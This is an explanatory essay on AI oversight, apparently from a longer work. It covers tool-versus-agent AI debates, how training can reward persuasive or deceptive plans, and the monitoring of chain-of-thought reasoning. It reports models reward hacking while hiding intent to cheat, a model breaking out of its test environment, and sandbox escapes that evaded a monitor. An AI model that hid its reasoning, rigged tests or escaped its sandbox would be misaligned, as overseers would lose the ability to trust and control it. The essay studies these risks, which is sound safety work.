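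*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system can be less safe when it refers every action to a reviewer than when it refers fewer, because the reviewer tires. Experienced users still pay some attention, however. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

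Data-flow rules reduce the number of approvals a person must give, because the system needs to ask only about actions that the rules don't already permit. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed across the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed, using OpenAI's o3-mini. An ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 on average, and FIDES needed 18.8. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when planning. Without any approvals, it completed 59.1% of the tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. Such rules can replace only the approvals that guard against attacks, because an agent that misunderstands a request can still follow every rule.

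What a person approves matters as much as how often they are asked. Prudentia can ask a user to vouch once for an email containing ten errands instead of approving ten separate actions, but the user then has to read the whole email carefully. Dongol shows that permission to use a tool is riskier than permission for an exact call. If a user approves a reply and the system records only that the agent may send one email, an injected instruction can make the agent send private data instead.

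In Bob's case, someone reviewing the program sees only the names `address` and `title`. If the interpreter pauses just before the last line, it can show the actual address and file, and the user can spot a stranger's address or the wrong document.

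## A very capable system that only writes plans for people to approve

Someone reviewing the plan to send Bob a document can tell what every step will do, because people send documents themselves. Suppose instead that a system far better at planning than any person writes a plan to cure cancer. The system can't act, and people can follow, change or reject the plan. This thought experiment is the main support for the strong relocation claim. The plan is readable and people make every decision, yet some researchers argue that the system would be nearly as dangerous as one that acted by itself.

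### Google Maps as a model of safe AI

The best-known version of the proposal comes from *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Karnofsky criticized the institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps is a tool. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can ask for another.

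Karnofsky distinguishes agents from tools by what they do after calculating which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent carries out A, while a tool shows people A, its likely effects and other actions that score well. In the tool's case, the planning system is the generator, the plan and its summary are the structure, and people are the executor. Neither calculating A nor displaying the results instructs the tool to make anything happen in the world, so Karnofsky sees no reason to expect trickery. A tool might still misinterpret the question and rank a bad plan first, but it would do so without any intent to deceive.

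Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the proposal leaves the hard parts unexplained. The system has to work out what the user wants, predict the effects of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain it. On a hard problem, the plan it finds depends partly on the goal and partly on which plans its search method reaches easily.

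Explaining a plan can be just as hard. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planning system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't work out for themselves how the protein will fold. Software such as AlphaFold 2 can now predict many protein shapes, but it is also a neural network, so people would be using one opaque system to check another.

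Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter to show a risk of scoring the explanations too. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient will die soon and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost. A system that picks explanations for their accuracy could favour self-fulfilling ones like this, while one that picks them for their results could favour falsehoods that lead people to act in ways that score well.

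*What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a forum post defending tools, replies that a tool would tend to choose its answer and decide how to present it separately, so nothing would push the presentation towards a particular effect on the patient. The design is sensible, but it still needs some standard for a good presentation.

### The summary that people read

Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, argues that most of the difficulty lies in this standard. A plan to end human suffering by killing everyone would appear as a list of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory, running a certain algorithm and emailing a certain politician. Each step would look harmless, so readers would rely on a summary to learn where the steps lead. Armstrong concludes that "the summary ability is nearly the entirety of the problem".

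If the designers count a summary as good when people in the future would call it good, a plan that altered people's minds until they did so would score very well. Asking people to rate the summaries doesn't solve this, because the raters don't know what the real plans would do. They could rate summaries of toy problems with known outcomes, but a system that summarizes those accurately may still misdescribe a plan that affects the whole world.

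Human approval rules out some plans. Armstrong imagines one that begins by killing Abdul and then Beatrice. An agent could carry it out, but people would stop after a murder or two, if they started at all, so the plan would not achieve its goal. But if the system takes this into account, it will favour plans that people won't want to stop until it is too late. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong adds that the best plans use the most effective resources available, which include the AI itself. The system may therefore recommend that people give it more to do.

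### Why the search might be dangerous

In a written dialogue with Yudkowsky in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked about a system that makes much better plans than people but only writes them down. Yudkowsky replied, "By what criterion is it selecting the plans that humans look at?" If a system designs a dangerous DNA sequence, having a person retype it into an email is not obviously safer than having the system send it to a laboratory itself.

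Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, paraphrases a conversation with another researcher, John Wentworth, about the same idea. Yudkowsky had asked readers not to present any single point from the 2021 dialogue as the key one, but one line of argument runs through both texts:

1. Some goals are so hard that only a very strong plan, beyond what people could devise, would achieve them.
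2. Most plans that would achieve such a goal involve gaining power and resources, because these help with almost anything.
3. Most ways of gaining power harm people, because human values are complex and few plans happen to respect all of them.
4. A search that selects plans for whether they would work will therefore tend to select harmful ones, whoever carries them out.
5. Reviewers can't reliably judge the consequences of plans that they could not have devised.
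6. So human approval does not make the system safe.

Premises 2 and 3 count possible plans, but a count predicts what a search will find only if the search isn't biased towards harmless plans. A model trained on human writing starts with the kinds of plans people write, most of which don't involve seizing power. Harmless plans should therefore be more likely than the count suggests, although training that rewards success strongly enough could gradually remove this bias.

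Ngo suggested limiting the system to a short, high-level plan. Yudkowsky answered that a one-line program can safely output "go save the world", but that plan is useless. If a short plan would work and people hadn't thought of it, the system must have done a lot of reasoning to find it, and the danger lies in that reasoning.

Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 dialogue, gave another reason to doubt inspection in a comment on Raemon's post. A complete plan for a complicated world would have to cover every way events might turn out, and would quickly become too long to write. In chess, for example, another commenter used past games to estimate that the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen would follow one fairly predictable opening for six moves only about 20% of the time. A workable plan for a long project therefore has to include a step such as "run this reasoning system and do what it recommends".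 Someone reading the plan can't tell what that system will recommend, just as someone reading the agent's program couldn't tell how the quarantined model would choose a supplier. Soares allowed that a cure for cancer might not need such a step, because a huge amount of fast trial and error could be enough.

### With and without a motive

A planning system might write harmful plans for either of two reasons, which people often confuse. It might have acquired an aim of its own in training and write plans that serve it. Or it might have no aim, but search so effectively for plans that achieve the stated goal that it finds harmful ones.

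*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, makes the case for a motive by arguing that AI systems tend to become more driven as companies train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) objects to the usual picture of a superintelligent system as a single rational agent, a picture researchers took from an idealized model of human decision makers. If that picture is wrong, the case for a motive is weaker.

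The argument about search applies even to a system that wants nothing. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever actions will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind or wants, but if killing its operators would lead to more paperclips, it could output actions that kill them. Karnofsky's point that a tool has no wants therefore addresses only the worry that the system might have a motive to cause harm.

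Ngo proposed a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be somewhat less dangerous, but pointed out that anyone could describe the real world to it as a hypothetical. The program would then be planning for the real world without any change inside it.

A system with a hostile aim might lie about its plan when questioned. But if a system has no aim and selects plans only for whether they would work, nothing pushes it to hide any harm in its plan, so a reviewer who asks the right question could get a true answer. Reading plans would then be well worth the effort, even though the search that produced them remains opaque.

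How the designers score the plans can destroy this advantage. Commenters on Armstrong's post discussed a request for a sturdy bridge. The system could score each plan by how good the bridge would be if people built it. Alternatively, it could predict what people will do after reading the plan, and score that:

score = chance that people approve the plan × quality of the resulting bridge.

With this formula, a more persuasive plan scores higher even if the bridge is no better.

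### The training dilemma

A similar problem arises when people train the system. If they reward plans for being likely to work, they don't account for any harm the plans do. If they reward plans that reviewers like, they also reward plans that persuade reviewers. Ngo noted in the 2021 dialogue that feedback on plans teaches a system to write plans that receive good feedback, which may not be good plans.

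Suppose a town asks for a plan to end its water shortage, and the system considers three.

| Plan | Chance it works | Chance reviewers approve | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a reservoir | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Take a neighbouring town's river, described plainly | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Take the same river, described as "regional water sharing" | 95% | 90% | 86% |

A reward for success favours taking the river, however the plan is described. A reward for approval favours the misleading description, whether or not success is also rewarded. The reservoir doesn't rank first under any of these rewards, although it is the only plan that doesn't harm the neighbours.

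The outcome changes if reviewers often notice that the description is misleading. Suppose they approve the plan only 5% of the time when they notice. The reservoir then ranks first if they notice more than 24% of the time with a reward for approval alone, or more than 54% of the time with a reward for approval and success together.

So the dilemma isn't absolute, but the detection rate won't stay fixed during training. Each time reviewers catch a misleading description, the reward for that kind of description falls, and the system can shift towards kinds they miss. This would be deception even if the system had no aims, because training would have rewarded it for giving readers false beliefs. Designers can reduce this pressure by using some checks only in audits, not in training. The system then gets no reward for learning to pass those checks, although it may still pass them by luck.

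### From chess to taking over the galaxy

In a comment on Raemon's post, Ngo pointed out that the argument has the same structure for any goal. Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with a series of other tasks and asked at which task the argument begins to hold. The table shows Ngo's answers, alongside what people could check before acting on the system's output.

| Task | Does the argument hold, in Ngo's view? | What people could check |
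|---|---|---|
| Beat a chess grandmaster | Clearly not | Whether each move is legal |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very likely not | The poem |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Probably not | Every step of a formal proof |
| Found a billion-dollar company; cure cancer; found a ten-trillion-dollar company; take over the USA; solve the problem of aligning AI with human aims | Unclear | Some steps, and forecasts of their effects |
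| Take over the galaxy | Yes, for the sake of argument | Very little |

Chess programs search through enormous numbers of moves and beat every human player without trying to gain power, so strong search is not dangerous in every setting. One commenter replied that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo agreed that this made sense but asked why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level. Nobody in the discussion had a precise answer.

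Another commenter objected that a sufficiently powerful system would be dangerous even at chess, because it might drug its opponent or seize more computers to avoid mistakes. Ngo agreed, but was asking whether people could build some system that does the task safely. A chess program can output only legal moves, so it can't output a plan to drug its opponent.

Ngo also expects machines to have different strengths from people. Evolution shaped humans to compete for power but hardly at all to do mathematics, so a machine might far surpass people at science before it is any good at taking over. Yudkowsky compared hoping for this to trying to build a car that drives well when painted red but can't drive when painted blue. He argued that the skills overlap so much that training for one is likely to produce the other.

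### Making plans easier to check

Premise 5 is the most promising to attack, since people can often check an answer that they could not have found. One commenter on Raemon's post argued that the rarity of good plans hardly matters if people can recognize them. Picking out a good plan takes about 7 bits of information if one plan in a hundred is good, and 33 bits if only one in ten billion is. Training on human judgements can supply that much, and the commenter thought it could supply far more.

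Another commenter objected that reviewers would almost never see a good plan to reward. Reading ten billion plans at ten hours each would take about 11 million years. The reply was that reviewers don't need to find a perfect plan, because they can compare two bad ones and reward the better. Researchers used such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people can judge at a glance. Comparison would work less well for cancer plans if premise 5 is true and reviewers can't tell which of two plans is better.

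Designers could also accept only plans made of steps whose effects people already understand. A commenter pointed out that this is why chess and mathematics are safe, since a program can check that every output is a legal move or a valid proof step. The restriction would exclude plans that depend on an unfamiliar molecule or unexplained software. It would still allow Armstrong's plan to fund a laboratory and email a politician, because people understand each of those steps, even though they could miss the combined effect.

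Weaker AI systems could help reviewers with that. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a chain in which people monitor a modest system, which monitors a stronger one, and so on up to the planner. Each system would only have to check one slightly more capable than itself. But errors add up along the chain. If each of five links is 95% reliable and they fail independently, the whole chain works only 77% of the time.

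People may also have less and less to contribute. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes chess tournaments in which people and programs played as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the person on the other team made a mistake. Gwern expects users of a planning tool to check its answers less as they come to trust it.

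### What the Riemann proof shows

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day and confirmed that every step was valid.

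No person has read the proof in any ordinary sense. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reviewers could not meaningfully approve a plan of that length. But as with the Navier–Stokes proof, people need to examine only the statement, which *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) describes as fairly compact.

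The outcome fits Ngo's guess that a safe system could probably solve the problem, and it fits Yudkowsky's view almost as well. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought people could plausibly build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not an agent, and he called this much easier than the tasks that would matter most for humanity's survival. He thought science would be harder, partly because it requires hypotheses about the real world and experiments to test them. Both had treated formal mathematics as one of the safer cases, so success there does little to decide between their views.

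The proof also didn't come from the kind of system that would best test Ngo's hope. A commenter on Armstrong's post had described such a system, a "Math Oracle" that receives only axioms and a statement to prove, knows nothing else about the world, and returns to its initial state after each problem. Claude is a general model that can also write software and discuss politics. It also had help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Finding all these abilities in one model gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim that skills come together, but a model can have an ability without being inclined to misuse it.

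Williams asks whether the result is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". It may be a warning sign of capability, since an AI system has now helped to complete the third task on Ngo's list. But it provides little evidence about whether plans for the next five tasks would be safe, because no proof checker can confirm how a company or a medical programme will affect people.

### An AI that explains but doesn't act

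*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system similar to tool AI that would explain observations instead of acting on the world or trying to please people. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and another answers questions using those theories. Both parts track uncertainty, so the system should not commit to a single theory when several fit the data.

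Suppose people ask it how likely a plan is to cause serious harm. A theory with a 90% chance of being right puts the risk at 1%, and a rival with a 10% chance puts it at 40%. Averaging over both gives

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%.

A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 1%. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such estimates as a guardrail that blocks risky actions by AI agents.

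This design addresses the worry about a motive, and it avoids part of the training dilemma by rewarding accurate explanations instead of approval. The worry about search comes back if someone asks the system which plan is most likely to cure cancer, because the system would again have to choose a plan based on whether it would work. Yudkowsky's objection to the hypothetical planner also applies, since someone could write a short program that asks for the best action and carries it out.

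Gwern's older economic objection to tools also applies: agents will outcompete systems that only give advice. If human review takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of that process, so companies have a strong reason to drop the review. Gwern also expects agents to learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An agent can match any tool by only giving advice, and can do better whenever acting helps.

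Using a Scientist AI only as a guardrail that judges other systems' plans avoids some of these problems, but a strong planner could still find harmful plans that the guardrail wrongly clears. If the guardrail wrongly clears one harmful plan in a million, and the planner tries a billion harmful plans, about a thousand will get through. The guardrail is much safer if the planner can't consult it during the search and has to submit one finished plan.

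## Reading the reasoning that comes before the answer

A plan to cure cancer doesn't show why the system chose it. But many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read that too. In the study of scheduling programs, only the written reasoning showed that the model had added a sensible-looking tie-break to reproduce an itinerary it had already worked out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

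However, no separate program runs or checks a chain of thought, so the answer doesn't have to follow from it. The main reason to trust the text at all is that a network can do only a limited amount of computation without writing intermediate text.

### Why long calculations have to be written down

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, for the current token and all earlier ones. Results therefore move up the stack and forward through the text. They can return to the bottom only through the token that the top layer produces, which the bottom layer reads at the next position.

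Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the last, and the network can do 10 steps before writing each token. The network then has to pass its intermediate results through written tokens at least 99 times. But to add up 1,000 numbers, it can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 10 rounds. So a transformer can do a lot of work without writing anything, if the work can be done in parallel.

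Planning seems to be partly serial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, some planning problems cannot be solved without many sequential steps, however much work is done in parallel. A network of limited depth would therefore struggle to do much planning between two tokens. If so, a long and original scheme would have to leave some mark on the text.

### Counting the steps between readable points

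Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent steps between readable points. To calculate it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count simple operations with at most two inputs, such as an addition or a multiplication. They work through the example of a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output.

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Steps |
|---|---|---|
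| First layer | Multiply the input by a weight; set negative results to zero | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second layer | Multiply four values by weights; add the four products in pairs; set negative results to zero | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply four values by weights; add the four products in pairs | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

The four units in a layer work at the same time, so they don't add to the count. Suppose the network runs three times, with each run taking the previous run's output as input. The opaque serial depth is still 9 if people can read the number that passes between runs, but 27 if they can't.

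These figures are upper bounds, because researchers count the steps in the network as its designers built it, and another arrangement might compute the same function in fewer steps. The formal definition uses the shallowest arrangement of a practical size, which researchers usually can't find. Without the size limit, a gigantic table listing the output for every possible input would make any network look shallow.

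For Gemma 3 27B, the open model whose bound of 11,662 steps came up earlier, the formula is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length the second term adds only 340 steps, and doubling the text adds just 20. The bound for the 1-billion-parameter version is 4,490, so a model with 27 times as many parameters has only 2.6 times the depth.

Other designs lose this property. A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next, so its opaque depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. Some experimental models feed their final hidden state back into the bottom layer in place of a token. If people can't read that state, each repetition adds another full pass through the network to the opaque depth. A model with a private memory that lasts between tasks has no limit on its opaque depth, because any amount of earlier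 computation could have produced what is in the memory.

Every such figure depends on a judgement about which points people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, or whether training pushed that information to resemble human writing. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second idea into a fixed standard. A point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code, and its designers have not since added other kinds of output or changed the model to use the tokens as another kind of data.

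A company can apply this standard before it trains a model, when it can still choose another design. But the figure doesn't reflect later training. If rewards for correct answers turned a model's reasoning into gibberish, the model's depth by this standard would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and want companies to report the figure alongside direct tests of the text.

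### DiffusionGemma's two figures

In Google's DiffusionGemma, the choice of which points count as readable changes the result by a factor of 26. Like Steerling, the model fills in a block of text over several rounds. After each round, it passes on a readable draft. It also passes on a long list of numbers for each position, which blends the embeddings of all the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

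Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated a bound on the model's opaque serial depth. The bound is 23,571 steps if the state between rounds counts as readable and 608,016 if it doesn't. These are about 1.1 and 28.6 times the 21,235 steps of Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary model DiffusionGemma is based on. The larger figure assumes the maximum of 48 rounds, but DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the figure to about a third.

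To find out which figure is right, the researchers limited the information the lists of numbers could carry. In one version they kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position and made all the others equally likely. In another they kept only tokens with a probability above 0.03. Either way, the model did as well as before on tests of programming, competition mathematics and science, so its performance evidently didn't depend on the information they removed.

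They then used 800 prompts from real users to check whether a reader could make sense of the surviving tokens. Most of the tokens that passed the probability threshold were guesses about the final text: the word that ended up in that position, a similar word, or a word that ended up nearby. The top-eight version kept many tokens that looked arbitrary, because by the late rounds the model often gives one word nearly all the probability and the other seven almost none.

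This is good evidence for the lower figure, but the surviving tokens kept their exact probabilities, and the bird classifier showed that an exact score can carry information its label doesn't describe. Rounding the probabilities would test whether that happened here. In a separate check by Engels and colleagues, monitors that read the model's output did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4.

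Readable snapshots also don't show how the model gets from one to the next. Every word in the block can change in every round, and later words can influence earlier ones. The researchers found early evidence that the model sometimes reasons out of order. They also warn that the result may not carry over to future models, because DiffusionGemma's design pulls the numbers towards the embeddings of real words, and heavy training on outcomes alone could make the same state much harder to read.

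### Reasoning written after the decision

The depth argument covers only tasks too long for a model to do without writing. On easier tasks, a model can reach an answer first and then write reasoning that leads to it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes/no question. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before it had written any reasoning.

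They used 500 training questions to average the activations that came before a "yes" and, separately, those that came before a "no", and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. This simple probe scored 500 new questions by how closely their activations matched the direction. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows averages over the five models.

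| Task | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging social behaviour | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

On the first two tasks, the activations before the first word of reasoning almost completely predict the answer, and writing out the reasoning hardly improves it. In logical deduction, writing helps the models more and the probe predicts their answers much less well, so the models seem to work out many of those answers as they write. The sports questions fall in between, because writing helps but the probe can already predict most answers.

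A probe might detect something that accompanies the answer without causing it. Cox and colleagues therefore added the probe's direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model wrote. This often flipped correct answers to wrong ones, and it did so more often than an equally large change in an unrelated direction did. The reasoning changed to fit the new answer. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a sports question, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

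The steering acted on every token of the reasoning, so it shows that the direction influences the answer, not that the model's state before the first word had already fixed it. The text still mattered in other tests. Although replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, inserting reasoning with a mistake in it changed more than half of the answers on the anachronism task in every model. Steering flipped few answers in a reasoning model, one trained to think at length, so the results may not extend to the systems that companies now use for hard work.

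Larger models rationalize too, even when nobody steers them or plants a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. In each pair, the correct answer to one question is "yes" and to the other is "no". Each model answered every question ten times.

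In 200 tries, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" 198 times when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned from the hemispheres. In 200 tries at the reverse question, it incorrectly answered "no" 126 times, often on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to that whole type of question were skewed towards "yes" or "no", and its errors were in the direction of that skew. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Giving Claude a larger thinking budget raised its rate slightly, because it made up reasons in cases where it had previously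 declined to answer.

Rewording a question might lead a model to recall different facts, and the researchers don't rule this out. They think rationalization is more likely, partly because probes could detect some of the lean before the reasoning began. The models are old, and the better ones did this very rarely. The finding still matters for anyone who reads traces, because each argument about the river looks reasonable, and a reader who saw only one would have little reason to suspect a lean towards "no".

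Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose cheaper tests that need only the model's own probabilities. To measure whether the reasoning is necessary, they compare the probability p of the model's answer after its reasoning with the probability q when it has to answer without any:

necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q).

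If p is 0.90 and q is 0.01, the score is about 0.96, and the model needs the text. If q is 0.88, the score is about 0.10, and the text made almost no difference. Two more tests use the same formula but change the text differently. Paraphrasing the reasoning should not affect the answer unless the model has encoded hidden information in its wording, which is a form of leakage. Replacing the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length should spoil the answer unless the model was computing it internally and writing filler. The researchers trained models to have each fault, and the tests distinguished between them.

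### Penalizing what the reasoning reveals

In 2025, Baker and colleagues took models that engaged in reward hacking and penalized them in training for reasoning that showed an intent to cheat. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept misbehaving.

Suppose a model earns 1 point when its code passes a set of tests. Honest work succeeds 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6 on average, while rigging the tests always earns 1. The developers then subtract 2 points whenever a monitor finds the intention to cheat in the reasoning. Cheating openly now earns −1, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1, which makes it the best option. The penalty has changed only what the model writes in its reasoning. It would reduce cheating only if the model couldn't cheat without writing about it.

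Like the misleading description of the town's water plan, this is deception that training rewards. The developers are also worse off than if they had done nothing, because the behaviour remains and they no longer have a warning of it.

Training pressure can also affect the reasoning indirectly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so rewarding answers that look good can also push the reasoning to look good. Over many training runs, developers may favour models whose reasoning doesn't reveal misbehaviour, even if they use the monitor only to find and fix flaws in their training tasks. But the paper also notes that supervising the reasoning could teach models to reason more safely.

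A little training pressure on a model's reasoning may do little harm. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some of its models during training, but concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence largely convincing. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

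Training may also repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to get past one. They applied it to three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, in one case by training against a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three.

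That is encouraging, but reasoning can be informative about an answer without causing it. A reader could easily predict Gemini's "no" from its argument about continents. A reward for informative text would therefore work better against reasoning that hides what a model is about to do than against reasoning that invents a justification for it.

### What models can now leave unwritten

In March 2026 the evidence looked fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models were poor at controlling what their reasoning showed, even when asked to. A model that can't shape its reasoning on request will probably also struggle to hide something in it.

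By November, the company was less optimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how well they control what they write in that reasoning. Models did better without written reasoning if their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some changes to their architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could each increase control over the reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

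Developers will find it hard to avoid this trend. The whole aim of a language model's initial training is to predict text well, and draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that improvements in prediction consistently increase what models can do without writing out their reasoning. A company that gave up those improvements would also give up much of the progress that comes with them.

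The UK government's AI Security Institute saw the same trend in models it tested before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had previously tested could get beyond problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

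Depth alone probably doesn't explain this jump. Sheffield and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Draganover cites a press report that Astra runs text through some of its layers repeatedly, which would add depth, but by the chief scientist's account the total stays within that factor of two. The time a student needs also doesn't show how many serial steps a network needs, because a network can recall results that a student has to derive and can try many approaches at once. Astra may make better use of a similar number of steps. A fixed depth still limits what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but the models in use so far may have been well below that limit.

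Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when the institute told them to, though this was still hard for them to keep up over tens of thousands of words. In another test, the institute told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

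Models also react to being watched. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them about a monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's own finding that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

The depth argument still holds after these results, but it applies to fewer tasks, because models need to write out their reasoning less often. A reader can no longer assume that a model recorded all its reasoning on a hard problem. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour requires long reasoning or is hard to conceal.

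### Where the inspection can stop

An overseer who doubts a program can read the reasoning behind it, but the network that wrote the program also wrote the reasoning. Asking the model to explain its reasoning produces more text from the same source. A second model could describe the first one's internal activations in words, but the second model is opaque too. This looks like a regress, because each step adds something readable but also raises the question of how it was produced.

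Researchers have already built describers of this kind, called natural language autoencoders. Sheffield and colleagues do not count the describers' text as readable if training has strongly pushed it to encode another network's activations, because the words may then work as a code rather than carry their ordinary meaning. They also worry that a model trained on a deeper model's output could be shallow enough to pass the depth standard and still learn a skill that only the deeper model could have discovered, such as hiding messages in ordinary text.

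A proof avoids the regress because its validity doesn't depend on where it came from. When no checker can verify the reasoning, a limit on opaque computation can also end the regress. An overseer doesn't need an explanation of every step between two tokens if there are too few steps to produce the danger in question. A model that had to work out a long plan to mislead its reviewers would need to write at least some of it down, either in plain words or in coded language, which the paraphrasing test could help expose.

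However, many harmful computations need little depth. The toy lender's network can link a postcode to "no stable income" in a handful of steps, far fewer than a large model can take between tokens. A strategy learned in training also needs little computation when the model runs, because the search for it took place during training. A limit on depth is therefore a better defence against schemes the model has to work out as it runs than against strategies it has already learned.

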